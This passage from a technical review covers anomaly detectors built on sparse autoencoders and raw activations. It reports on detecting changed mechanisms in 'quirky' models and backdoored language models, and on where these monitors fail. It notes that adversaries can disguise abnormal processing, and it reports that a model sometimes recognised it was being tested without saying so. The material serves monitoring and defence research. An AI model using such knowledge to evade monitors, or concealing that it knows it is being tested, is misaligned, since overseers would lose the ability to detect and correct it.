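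| Directions for each class | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard detector alone) | 0.799 | 0.747 | 0.789 |
| Random directions | 0.796 | 0.745 | 0.785 |
| Randomly chosen latents | 0.793 | 0.748 | 0.780 |
| Principal components of the class | 0.816 | 0.767 | 0.814 |
| Most active latents of the class | 0.812 | 0.782 | 0.809 |

Random latents do not help, so an SAE's directions have no general advantage. The gain comes from choosing directions along which a particular class is active, and principal components, which need no SAE, work about as well. Principal components were slightly better on the two transformers and worse on ResNet-50. The SAE was more consistent across seven classifiers, never more than 0.009 below the best set of directions, while principal components were as much as 0.019 below. Shin and Kim suggest that this is because the principal components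 for a class depend only on that class's images, while the SAE learns its directions from all the classes together.

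## Detecting a changed mechanism in fine-tuned "quirky" models

Most of the one-class detectors described so far were used to detect unusual content, such as a harmful request or a picture of an unfamiliar object. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to detect an unusual process inside the model, even when the input looks ordinary. Testing this requires a model known to work in two different ways, which researchers usually create by fine-tuning.

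### Alice's answers and Bob's rules

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer two-choice questions correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice, and by a faulty rule when it contains the name Bob. They called these models "quirky". Each dataset has its own rule:

- **Addition.** Bob accepts a sum if it equals the true sum with the first digit raised by one, so he accepts 12 + 14 = 36 and rejects 12 + 14 = 26.
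- **Sentiment.** Bob calls a product review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.
- **Population.** Asked whether a city has more than 30,000 people, Bob says yes if it is in one of the ten most populous countries.

These rules often give the right answer, so the question and answer can both look normal and contain nothing that a filter for harmful content would flag.

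The detector learns only from a trusted set, Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions. It must then distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's, and a detector that reacts only to difficulty will flag both equally often. This setup imitates a practical problem, since people can often check a model's answers only on easy material.

Mallen and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.95 on this task, but every anomalous prompt contained the same name, so a detector could succeed by flagging the name "Bob". In April 2025, Johnston and colleagues at EleutherAI made the test harder by using 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names, with four of the Alice-like names in the trusted set and the last twelve of each kind in the test set. On Mistral 7B, a raw Mahalanobis detector did worse or no better with the extra names on every dataset except modular addition.

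The new names may not remove the problem entirely, because the model must still identify which group a name belongs to before it can choose a rule, and a detector might respond to the group instead of the rule. On Llama 3.1 8B, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.750 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.712 where they differ, so its performance doesn't depend on Bob being wrong. This result is consistent with either a good mechanistic detector or one that responds to Bob-like names.

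### Raw and sparse scores on Llama 3.1 8B

According to its *MAD research update* (MAD stands for mechanistic anomaly detection), EleutherAI wanted to try SAEs because Alice's and Bob's ways of answering might draw on different concepts, and anomalies might be easier to detect in a basis that separates those concepts.

Johnston and colleagues then compared four scores. Two of them, the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, use raw activations. The local outlier factor compares the density of the trusted data around a new activation with the density around its nearest neighbours. If the new activation is about 3 units from its neighbours, and they are about 1 unit from their own, the score is about 3. A score near 1 is normal.

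The other two use sparse codes. One counts the active latents that were never active on trusted data (the new-latent count), and the other computes the diagonal Mahalanobis distance, which treats latents as independent.

The two sparse scores may overlap more than one would expect from their definitions. The diagonal distance divides by each latent's variance on trusted data. A latent that is never active there has zero variance, so the distance needs a small constant added to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. The smaller that constant, the more such a latent dominates the distance when it becomes active.

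The table gives AUROCs for each detector's scores combined across layers. The last two columns are averages of the results Johnston and colleagues list for individual datasets.

| Score | Reads | All ten datasets | Five arithmetic | Five others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | Raw activation | 0.762 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Raw activation | 0.741 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| New-latent count | Sparse code | 0.737 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
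| Diagonal Mahalanobis distance | Sparse code | 0.729 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

The sparse codes did about as well as the raw activations, much as Chen and colleagues found for harmful text. Every detector scores nearly perfectly on arithmetic and close to chance on the other tasks. The local outlier factor's small lead means little because it comes from SciQ, a set of science questions. Without SciQ, both raw-activation detectors average 0.783.

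Llama never properly learned to answer differently for Bob on SciQ, hemisphere or natural language inference. Johnston and colleagues planned to exclude such datasets, but their published averages match the mean over all ten. Without these three, each of the four scores averages between 0.84 and 0.86.

The test was therefore unlikely to reveal an advantage for sparse codes. Five datasets were already almost solved, and three contained no learned quirk to detect. In the other two, population and sentiment, Llama did follow Bob's rule and the raw detectors failed, but the sparse detectors also failed, with AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.49.

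EleutherAI called its overall results discouraging in *MAD research update 2* and paused the work. The team concluded that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect.

### Layers and the choice of SAE

The SAEs were trained on the base version of Llama, not the fine-tuned quirky versions. Fine-tuning may have created directions that the SAEs had no latents for. Google DeepMind's SAEs improved after extra training on chat data, so SAEs trained on the quirky models might have done better.

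EleutherAI also had SAEs for only two layers, 23 and 29, while the raw detectors covered more, so the single-layer averages are not directly comparable. On the arithmetic datasets, the average AUROC at a single layer is 0.91 for the raw Mahalanobis distance and 0.99 for each sparse score, but some of that gap may come from the additional layers in the raw average.

EleutherAI also had normalising flows for the same two layers. These are trained, invertible networks that turn activations into numbers with a simple known distribution. Mahalanobis distances on these numbers performed the same as those on raw activations from the same layers, and also averaged 0.99 on arithmetic. The apparent advantage of sparse autoencoders at single layers therefore comes from the choice of layers.

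Across all ten datasets, the Mahalanobis distance on the flow's output averaged 0.737, almost the same as on raw activations. The flow's own density score averaged only 0.581. EleutherAI suspects that the fine-tuning or the unusual prompts moved the activations away from the distribution the flow had learned. In this test, the choice of score mattered far more than the choice among three representations of the activations.

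### Why the scores rise and fall together

Johnston and colleagues correlated the AUROCs of pairs of detectors across datasets and layers. The raw Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the new-latent count and 0.97 with the local outlier factor. Activation-based detectors thus tend to succeed and fail on the same datasets, whether they use raw activations or sparse autoencoder latents.

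These are correlations between AUROCs, not between alarms on individual inputs. If two detectors both score about 1.0 on arithmetic and 0.5 elsewhere, their AUROCs will be highly correlated even if they flag different sentiment questions as anomalous. Comparing their scores input by input would show whether they flag the same inputs.

The distance between Alice's and Bob's average activations explains much of the shared pattern. Johnston and colleagues measured it as

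S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / (total variance of the activations)

No detector did well where the separation S was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1. Alice and Bob were less separated in Llama than in Mistral. An SAE takes the same activations as input, so it starts from the same small separation.

The information may still be present even when the separation is small. Johnston and colleagues also tried a score called quantum entropy, which uses a batch of unlabelled test inputs as well as the trusted set. It rescales the test data by the covariance of the trusted data, finds the direction in which the rescaled data vary most, and gives extra weight to distance along that direction. If many test inputs are anomalous in the same way, that direction may point towards the anomaly.

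With this method, the AUROC for raw activations on Llama's sentiment dataset rose from 0.541 to 0.789, so the activations contained evidence of Bob's rule. A better basis might have let a simple one-class score detect it, but these SAEs did not. The average over all ten datasets rose from 0.741 to 0.791, a larger change than either sparse score produced. The method needs a collection of untrusted inputs, so it cannot catch the first anomaly as it happens.

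### Measuring effects instead of activations

The model might also use mostly the same internal features for Alice and Bob prompts. EleutherAI suggested that it might compute both answers for every prompt and choose between them at the end. An SAE could then show much the same latents for both kinds of prompt, and only the latents' effect on the answer would differ.

Attribution patching estimates such effects. For each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), it estimates how much the model's preference between its two answers would change if the head's output were replaced by its average. To a first approximation, the change is

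Δ = (ō − o) · g

where o is the head's output, ō is its average, and g is the gradient of the difference between the two answers' scores. If o is (2, 1), ō is (1, 1) and g is (0.5, 3), the estimated change is −0.5. A small activation can have a large effect, and a large activation can have none. Johnston and colleagues collected these estimates for all the heads in a layer and applied the same one-class scores to them.

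On average, this did not beat reading the activations. With the local outlier factor, attribution scored 0.730 on Llama against 0.762 for raw activations, and 0.850 on Mistral against 0.846. But it worked in some cases where activations failed:

| Dataset | Mahalanobis distance, raw activations | Local outlier factor, attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, natural language inference | 0.57 | 0.93 |
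| Llama, sentiment | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Llama, average of five arithmetic datasets | 0.99 | 0.93 |

A related method trains a probe to predict the model's answers and estimates how much changes inside the model would reduce the probe's accuracy. It reached 0.74 on Llama's sentiment dataset. Johnston and colleagues found several cases in which activation-based detectors were no better than chance and attribution did modestly better, but the reverse was much less common.

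They report a correlation of only 0.60 between the AUROCs of the raw Mahalanobis distance and those of attribution with the local outlier factor, compared with 0.99 for the SAE score. The two figures cover different cases, because the SAE results exist only for Llama and for fewer layers. On Llama's ten datasets, with scores combined across layers, the correlation with attribution is 0.98, almost as high as with the SAE score. The individual cases in the table, above all natural language inference on Mistral, are therefore better evidence than the 0.60 correlation that attribution supplies an independent signal.

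Simple ways of combining activations and attributions did not help on average. In EleutherAI's first round of tests on Mistral, activations alone averaged 0.871. Joining the activations and attributions into one vector gave 0.850, and averaging their separate anomaly scores gave 0.843. The choice of method made a large difference on natural language inference, where the joined vector scored 0.47 and the averaged scores reached 0.91, keeping most of attribution's advantage.

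Combining signals has worked elsewhere. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) looks for hidden triggers in the inputs of small language models. It scores each token by the attention it receives and by its gradient. The combined score separated clean film reviews from manipulated ones more clearly than either score alone.

### Functional attribution

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, move further away from activations. They ask whether trusted examples can explain an output through the model parameters they share with it. If two inputs rely on the same internal machinery, a small change to that machinery should affect the model's loss on both. The method has four steps:

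1. Treat the model's own output on the new input as the correct label. The loss then measures how unlikely a model finds that output.
2. Create many slightly altered copies of the model by taking random steps around its trained weights, with a pull back towards them. The language-model tests used 1,000.
3. Record the loss on the new input and on every trusted example for each copy.
4. Correlate the new input's losses with those of each trusted example, and average the correlations. A low average indicates an anomaly.

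Suppose a trusted example has losses of 1, 2 and 3 on three copies. If another input has losses of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, its losses have a correlation of 1 with those of the trusted example, so the two may share a mechanism. An input with losses of 2, 1 and 2 has a correlation of 0 with the trusted example.

For small changes to the weights, the covariance of two inputs' losses is approximately

∇ℓ(x)ᵀ Σ ∇ℓ(z)

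where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and Σ is the covariance of the weight changes. The method therefore compares how two outputs depend on the weights, whereas a raw or sparse detector compares the activations themselves.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested this on language models with backdoors, which answer normally unless a trigger in the prompt makes them reply with a fixed hostile phrase. The trigger is either a special tag or a short biography from which the model must infer that the user is a software engineer. The table compares the resulting AUROCs with those of four detectors that read activations, including two versions of the Mahalanobis distance.

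| Trigger | Model | Mahalanobis distance | Best of the four activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, after 1,024 training examples | Gemma 2 2B | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Tag, after 4,096 training examples | Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag, after 1,024 training examples | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Tag, after 4,096 training examples | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
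| User is a software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The advantage is largest when the backdoor is new or the model must infer the trigger from context. Activation-based detectors are also vulnerable to deliberate concealment, because an adversary can make abnormal processing produce normal-looking activations.

These backdoors are an imperfect test of mechanistic anomaly detection because the output they trigger is itself abnormal, and a text filter could catch the hostile phrase. Functional attribution measures the loss on the reply, so some of its success may come from how different the phrase is from an ordinary answer.

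A quirky model avoids this problem because Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". On quirky addition, Lyons Keenan and colleagues reached an AUROC of 1.0 with a version of functional attribution that compares all the test inputs with one another. But they used the original two names and did not make the test questions harder than the trusted ones. The raw Mahalanobis detector also scored 1.000 on Llama's addition dataset, with new names and harder questions. Their result shows that functional attribution can work when the outputs look alike, but not that it works better than reading activations.

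Functional attribution also isn't better at every kind of anomaly detection. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the version that scores one image at a time had an AUROC of 0.865 on unfamiliar images that resembled the training data, compared with 0.906 for a nearest-neighbour detector. Functional attribution may be more useful for detecting a changed mechanism than for detecting unfamiliar content.

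It is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running an activation-based detector first and passing suspicious inputs to the slower method. This would work poorly for the software-engineer trigger if the first detector were a Mahalanobis distance. With an AUROC of 0.554, it would have to pass on a large share of normal inputs to avoid missing most of the anomalies.

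### A new source or a new basis

On the quirky Llama models, switching from the raw Mahalanobis distance to a sparse score changed the average AUROC by about 0.01, while adding unlabelled test inputs raised it by 0.05. Attribution worked on some datasets where activations failed, and functional attribution beat the best activation-based detector by 0.22 on the software-engineer backdoor. These gains come from different models and tasks, so their sizes are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a new source of evidence may improve detection more than a new basis for the same activations.

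Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested their method only on quirky addition, where raw activations already work, and did not compare it with an SAE detector. Llama on the population and sentiment datasets would be a stronger test. There the model follows Bob's rule, its answers look normal, and one-class detectors fail on both raw activations and sparse features.

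## What an alarm in sparse features explains, and what it costs

Detectors on sparse codes and on raw activations often perform about equally well, so an operator might choose between them by the information they provide after an alarm. A reviewer has to decide whether the flagged prompt is dangerous or merely unusual, and the two kinds of detector provide different information for that decision.

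### What the reviewer sees

A linear probe on raw activations produces a score, such as 0.97 against a threshold of 0.90. The score comes from a sum of 4,096 terms, but listing the largest ones would not help explain it, because a single entry of an activation rarely means much by itself. Mahalanobis distances and Gaussian mixtures have the same limitation. An operator can use a probe to score every token and see where in the text the evidence lies, or show the most similar normal inputs alongside a density model's score, but neither explains what the detector reacted to.

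Scores on a sparse code also split into terms, but each term belongs to a latent that may have a name. In a k-sparse probe, latent j contributes wⱼzⱼ. In FREQMASK-KM, the simpler of Chen and colleagues' two detectors, it contributes the absolute difference between its strength and its value at the nearest cluster centre. In the earlier example with strengths (4, 0, 1) and centre (2, 0.5, 1), the first latent contributes 2 of the score's 2.5 points, or 80%. SAID, the image detector, raises an alarm when the code has too little in common with the predicted class, so the reviewer needs to know which of that class's usual latents are missing.

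### Ranking, naming and checking latents

Turning a ranked latent into a usable explanation takes more work. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) gives a worked example from OpenAI. They started from known bad replies rather than a detector's alarm, but a reviewer could follow the same steps. Their model had been fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and had begun to misbehave on other subjects too.

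1. **Rank.** They collected 35 pairs of good and bad replies to the same prompts. For each latent, they estimated how much its direction d had raised the probability of the bad reply relative to the good one. As in attribution patching, the estimate for one reply is a first-order approximation, −(g·d)((a − ā)·d), where a is the activation, ā is its average over many prompts and g is the gradient of the loss on that reply. They kept the 100 latents with the largest difference between bad and good replies.
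2. **Name.** They looked for a description of each leading latent.
3. **Check.** They artificially strengthened or weakened each latent while a model wrote new replies, a technique called steering, and had GPT-5 grade the results.

The top latent got a different description from each source of evidence:

| Evidence | Description |
|---|---|
| Output words closest to the latent's direction | "Outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable", "evil" |
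| Ordinary web texts that activate it most | Long-form political argument |
| Replies written while the researchers strengthened it | Provocative, aggressive and incendiary |

The researchers named this latent the "provocative" feature. Strengthening it in a well-behaved model increased misaligned replies by 53%, the largest increase among the latents they tested. A reviewer who saw only its label from the web texts, "political argument", might have dismissed an alarm about bad health advice as a mistake.

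Dupre la Tour and Mossing also ranked latents by how much their strengths differed between the misaligned model and a well-behaved one. Fewer of the top 100 latents in this ranking changed the model's behaviour under steering. A latent can differ widely between good and bad cases without contributing to the bad ones, which is a reason for caution about the usual rule for choosing a sparse probe's latents.

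### Finding faults in training data

The best-documented benefit of named latents is that they can reveal flaws in the data before a detector goes into use. When Smith and colleagues ranked latents by how well they separated harmful HarmBench prompts from harmless Alpaca ones, one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. That was how they discovered that the harmful prompts were all instructions, while some of the Alpaca prompts were questions.

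This kind of fault cannot show up in validation scores, because the validation prompts come from the same two collections. The clean-up helped the dense probe too, so the SAE may have contributed to that probe's near-perfect result on new data. Comparing AUROCs would not measure that contribution.

Smith and colleagues were not sure they would have noticed the missing questions with linear probes alone, without reading through the data by hand. They add that the SAE does not have to come from the monitored model. The fault is in the texts, so latents from a small open model can reveal it before anyone trains a probe on a larger one.

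Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to find similar faults in datasets, then showed that a linear probe could find them too. In a collection of human and ChatGPT texts, a latent that responded mainly to punctuation separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. When they ran a logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, the highest-scoring tokens were also punctuation. A raw-activation probe also picked out many of the mislabelled sentences in CoLA, the grammar dataset.

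This shows that the SAE was not necessary, although the researchers already knew the answers when they tried the simpler method. Someone starting with the probe's top-scoring tokens might not have drawn the right conclusion. Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge two advantages of SAEs. Websites for browsing labelled latents already exist, and separate latents can reveal several independent faults, while a probe's top texts show only the most prominent pattern.

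The operator of a one-class detector has no set of harmful examples to compare with the normal data, but can compare false alarms with the normal data. Feng and colleagues' combined detector flagged almost every harmless Swahili conversation. If a latent for Swahili had ranked first among the latents listed for each alarm, a reviewer could have identified the cause after reading a few alarms.

### How labels go wrong

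A language model usually writes a latent's label after reading some texts on which the latent is strongly active and others on which it is not. Researchers test the label by having a model use it to predict how strongly the latent activates on other texts, then correlating the predictions with the actual activations.

Some labels are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 but was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors". Others are accurate but incomplete, such as that of the "living room" latent, which did not respond to the French phrase. A reviewer can therefore use an active latent as a lead, but a latent's inactivity is weak evidence that its concept is absent.

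An SAE's average label score can also overstate the quality of the labels a reviewer will see. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, an SAE in which most latents each detect one specific pair of tokens, while a few uninterpretable latents do all the reconstruction. The average score would be very high, but the uninterpretable latents would be active on almost every text. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each label's score by how often its latent is active. In their own SAEs, latents that were active more often tended to have worse labels, and those active on more than 10% of tokens often seemed to have no clear meaning.

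This is a particular problem for FREQMASK-KM, whose alarms mostly come from common latents activating at unusual strengths. Even if the label is correct, a reviewer would learn very little from "sentence structure, 4 instead of 2". A labelled probe can select rarer and more specific latents, so its alarms should be easier to explain.

### Labels on abnormal inputs

Labels usually describe normal data, but a one-class detector raises alarms on inputs unlike that data. Karmacharya and colleagues tested how well labels work on such inputs. For each latent in SAID, they showed GPT-5.5 the ImageNet training photographs that most activated the latent and asked for a short description. The prompt included sample answers, such as "white and brown dogs" and "spiders on a spider web".

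They then took 200 normal images, 200 images of unfamiliar things and 200 altered images of familiar things. For each image, they used GPT-5.5 to judge whether the labels of the three most active latents at each layer could describe it. The labels fitted normal images more often than either kind of abnormal image, and the gap was larger in later layers. Karmacharya and colleagues caution that a mismatch in a late layer may reflect a difference that arose earlier in the network.

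The same model wrote and judged the labels. It was told to reject a label only if it clearly did not fit, so the agreement rates are probably too high. The difference in agreement between normal and abnormal images is more informative than the rates, because the lenient rule applied to both.

A mismatch between a latent's label and the image can be a sign that the image is abnormal, but it makes the label a poor explanation. If a medical scan activates a latent labeled "spiders on a spider web", a reviewer may infer that the scan has thin radiating lines, or may learn nothing. SAID's SAEs also activate a fixed number of latents for every image, up to 384, so they produce a full list of labels even when none fits.

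In SAEs without a fixed number of active latents, unfamiliar inputs activate more latents than familiar ones and often have a larger reconstruction error, according to *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), a study of language models. The reviewer of an abnormal input therefore tends to get a longer list of labels that accounts for less of the activation.

### Discovery and detection

Given these weaknesses, researchers disagree about what SAEs are for. Nanda thinks most of their interesting applications are in discovery and generating hypotheses. He leans towards making such work a central focus of the field, but sees good arguments on both sides.

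Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, develop this view into a general rule. SAEs have lost to simple baselines in tasks where the researcher specifies the concept in advance, such as detecting a given concept or steering a model towards one. They have done better when researchers are trying to discover the concept, such as what makes people click on a headline. In one study of this question, researchers trained an SAE on representations of the headlines, selected the latents that predicted clicks and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE.

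Part of the argument is that an unreliable latent does less harm when it suggests a hypothesis than when it serves as a detector. Once a latent has suggested that headlines about protests get more clicks, a researcher can label the headlines directly and test the idea without the latent, so it matters little if the latent missed some of them. In a detector, every case the latent misses is a missed alarm. Peng and colleagues do not rule out using SAEs for known concepts, and they mention increasingly positive results there.

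The distinction between detecting known concepts and discovering unknown ones applies to the two families of detector. A labelled probe is trained to detect a known concept, so there is little reason to expect an SAE to improve it. A one-class alarm doesn't identify what is abnormal about an input, and finding that out is a discovery task. However, the latents can show what is abnormal only if the SAE has learned the relevant concept, and SAEs often miss rare concepts.

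Marks estimates that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from discovering unanticipated problems. He sees more value in controlling which information a model relies on when no available data isolate the unwanted information. For example, a model may output the answer it represents as true or the answer it predicts a person would believe. If the two agree throughout the training data, no labelled set separates them, but someone who recognises the corresponding latents could remove the unwanted one. His SHIFT experiment removed gender latents in this way, although the researchers already knew that gender was the problem.

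Another participant in the discussion doubted that this situation would arise often, since the effort spent on interpretability could go into collecting better data instead. Other methods can also work for discovery. Marks reports that semantic search, which retrieves texts by meaning, was a good baseline in an exercise where teams looked for a model's hidden objective.

### Explaining raw activations in words

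Newer methods describe activations without a fixed list of latents. Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each principal component from the texts that scored highest and lowest on it, and the same method works for a linear probe's direction. But that description applies to the detector as a whole and doesn't explain a particular alarm.

Anthropic's Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replace the sparse code with ordinary text in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model describes an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The researchers train the two together with reinforcement learning to make the rebuilt activation accurate, and they report that the descriptions become more informative as training continues. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring models' internals,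 acknowledges earlier methods for translating activations into text and says the new one differs mainly in using a pair of models that need little supervision.

The method has already been useful in audits. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, it revealed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was being tested without saying so. In an automated benchmark where agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with these descriptions outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

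For an abnormal input, a newly written description has an advantage over labels drawn from normal data because it can combine concepts in new ways. But training rewards accurate reconstruction, which does not guarantee that every statement in the description is true. The describing model may also be less reliable on activations unlike those it has seen. The audits tested whether the descriptions are useful to investigators, but did not test how well they explain alarms.

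### Computing costs

The table lists the estimated number of multiplications each detector needs per token, assuming 4,096 activation entries and 16,384 latents. For comparison, a language model with 8 billion parameters performs about 8 billion multiplications per token.

| Computation | Multiplications per token | Share of the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 4,096 | 0.00005% |
| Gaussian mixture, 50 clusters with diagonal covariances | 0.4 million | 0.005% |
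| Sparse probe, computing only its 128 latents | 0.5 million | 0.007% |
| Mahalanobis distance, full covariance | 17 million | 0.2% |
| SAE encoder, all latents | 67 million | 0.8% |

The full encoder needs 16,384 times as many multiplications as the linear probe but still adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model. A sparse probe can avoid most of this computation by computing only the latents it uses. This doesn't work for TopK SAEs, which must compare all the latents to find the largest. FREQMASK-KM scores only a small share of the latents, but it also needs all of them to find the nearest cluster.

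Larger dictionaries require more computation. Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically use an SAE with 2 million latents. Encoding an activation with 4,096 entries would then take about 8 billion multiplications per token, roughly as many as running the 8-billion-parameter model itself. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* suggests that a complete map of a frontier model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features.

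Training usually takes most of the compute. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on 500 million tokens, Gao and colleagues used 40 billion for their SAE with 16 million latents, and Tillman and Mossing's SAE for GPT-4o used 136 billion tokens of pre-training data. By comparison, Google DeepMind's dense probe needed 4,046 labelled prompts. Chen and colleagues limited the compute by training small SAEs on activations from their own safe examples. Of their two detectors, FREQMASK-KM needs almost no compute beyond training the SAEs, while LEARNEDMASK-LORA must also fit a mask and an adapter for every cluster.

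An SAE also works only at the layer it was trained for, so Google's Gemma Scope collection includes 34 SAEs for Gemma 3 4B, one for each layer. Operators of popular open models can download such SAEs for free. *The Signs Were Always There* builds its dictionary from the unembedding matrix, without training. In sparse probing, this dictionary kept 92–100% of a trained SAE's above-chance accuracy.

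### Raw alarms with sparse explanations

An operator can use a raw-activation detector to raise alarms and run the SAE only on flagged inputs. If the detector flags 5% of inputs, and these are about as long as the rest, SAE encoding takes an average of 3.4 million multiplications per token across all inputs, instead of 67 million. Language models then need to label only the latents that appear in alarms. The operator still has to train or download the SAE, but features it fails to capture no longer cause missed alarms, because it plays no part in detection.

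The SAE can explain the raw detector's score directly. Write the activation as x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c + r, where r is the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. A linear probe's score before the squashing function is then

w·x + b = z₁(w·d₁) + z₂(w·d₂) + … + w·r + (w·c + b)

Each latent's term is its contribution to the alarm, and w·r is the part that no latent accounts for. Suppose the score is 5, the constant in the last brackets is −1, a weapons latent contributes 3, and a role-play latent contributes 1. Then w·r is 2, a third of the positive evidence. If w·r were 5 and the latents contributed only 1 in total, the reviewer would know to ignore the latents' labels and read the text.

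A Mahalanobis distance splits in a similar way. With u = C⁻¹(x − μ), the squared distance is

d² = (z₁ − z̄₁)(u·d₁) + (z₂ − z̄₂)(u·d₂) + … + u·(r − r̄)

where z̄ and r̄ are averages over the normal data. The terms show which latents are unusually strong or weak in a way that matters to the detector. An anomaly outside the dictionary appears mostly in the last term. These are exact identities, but they explain only the detector's score, not why the model produced its output. Large positive and negative terms can also cancel, so a reviewer should see both.

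Systems with a low-compute first stage are already common. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that combining probes with larger classifiers can greatly reduce compute and errors. In those systems the second stage corrects the first, whereas an SAE that only explains alarms leaves the reviewer to reject the false ones. A natural language autoencoder could also explain alarms. Writing a 100-token description with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 800 billion multiplications, roughly 12,000 times as many as encoding one activation with the SAE. That may be practical for a few flagged tokens but not for all traffic.

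Smith and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Karmacharya and colleagues measured the accuracy of detectors or labels but not of people's decisions, so their results do not show whether either kind of explanation helps reviewers. A direct test would give one group of reviewers the flagged text and its score, give another group the named latents as well, and compare how often each group recognises a false alarm.
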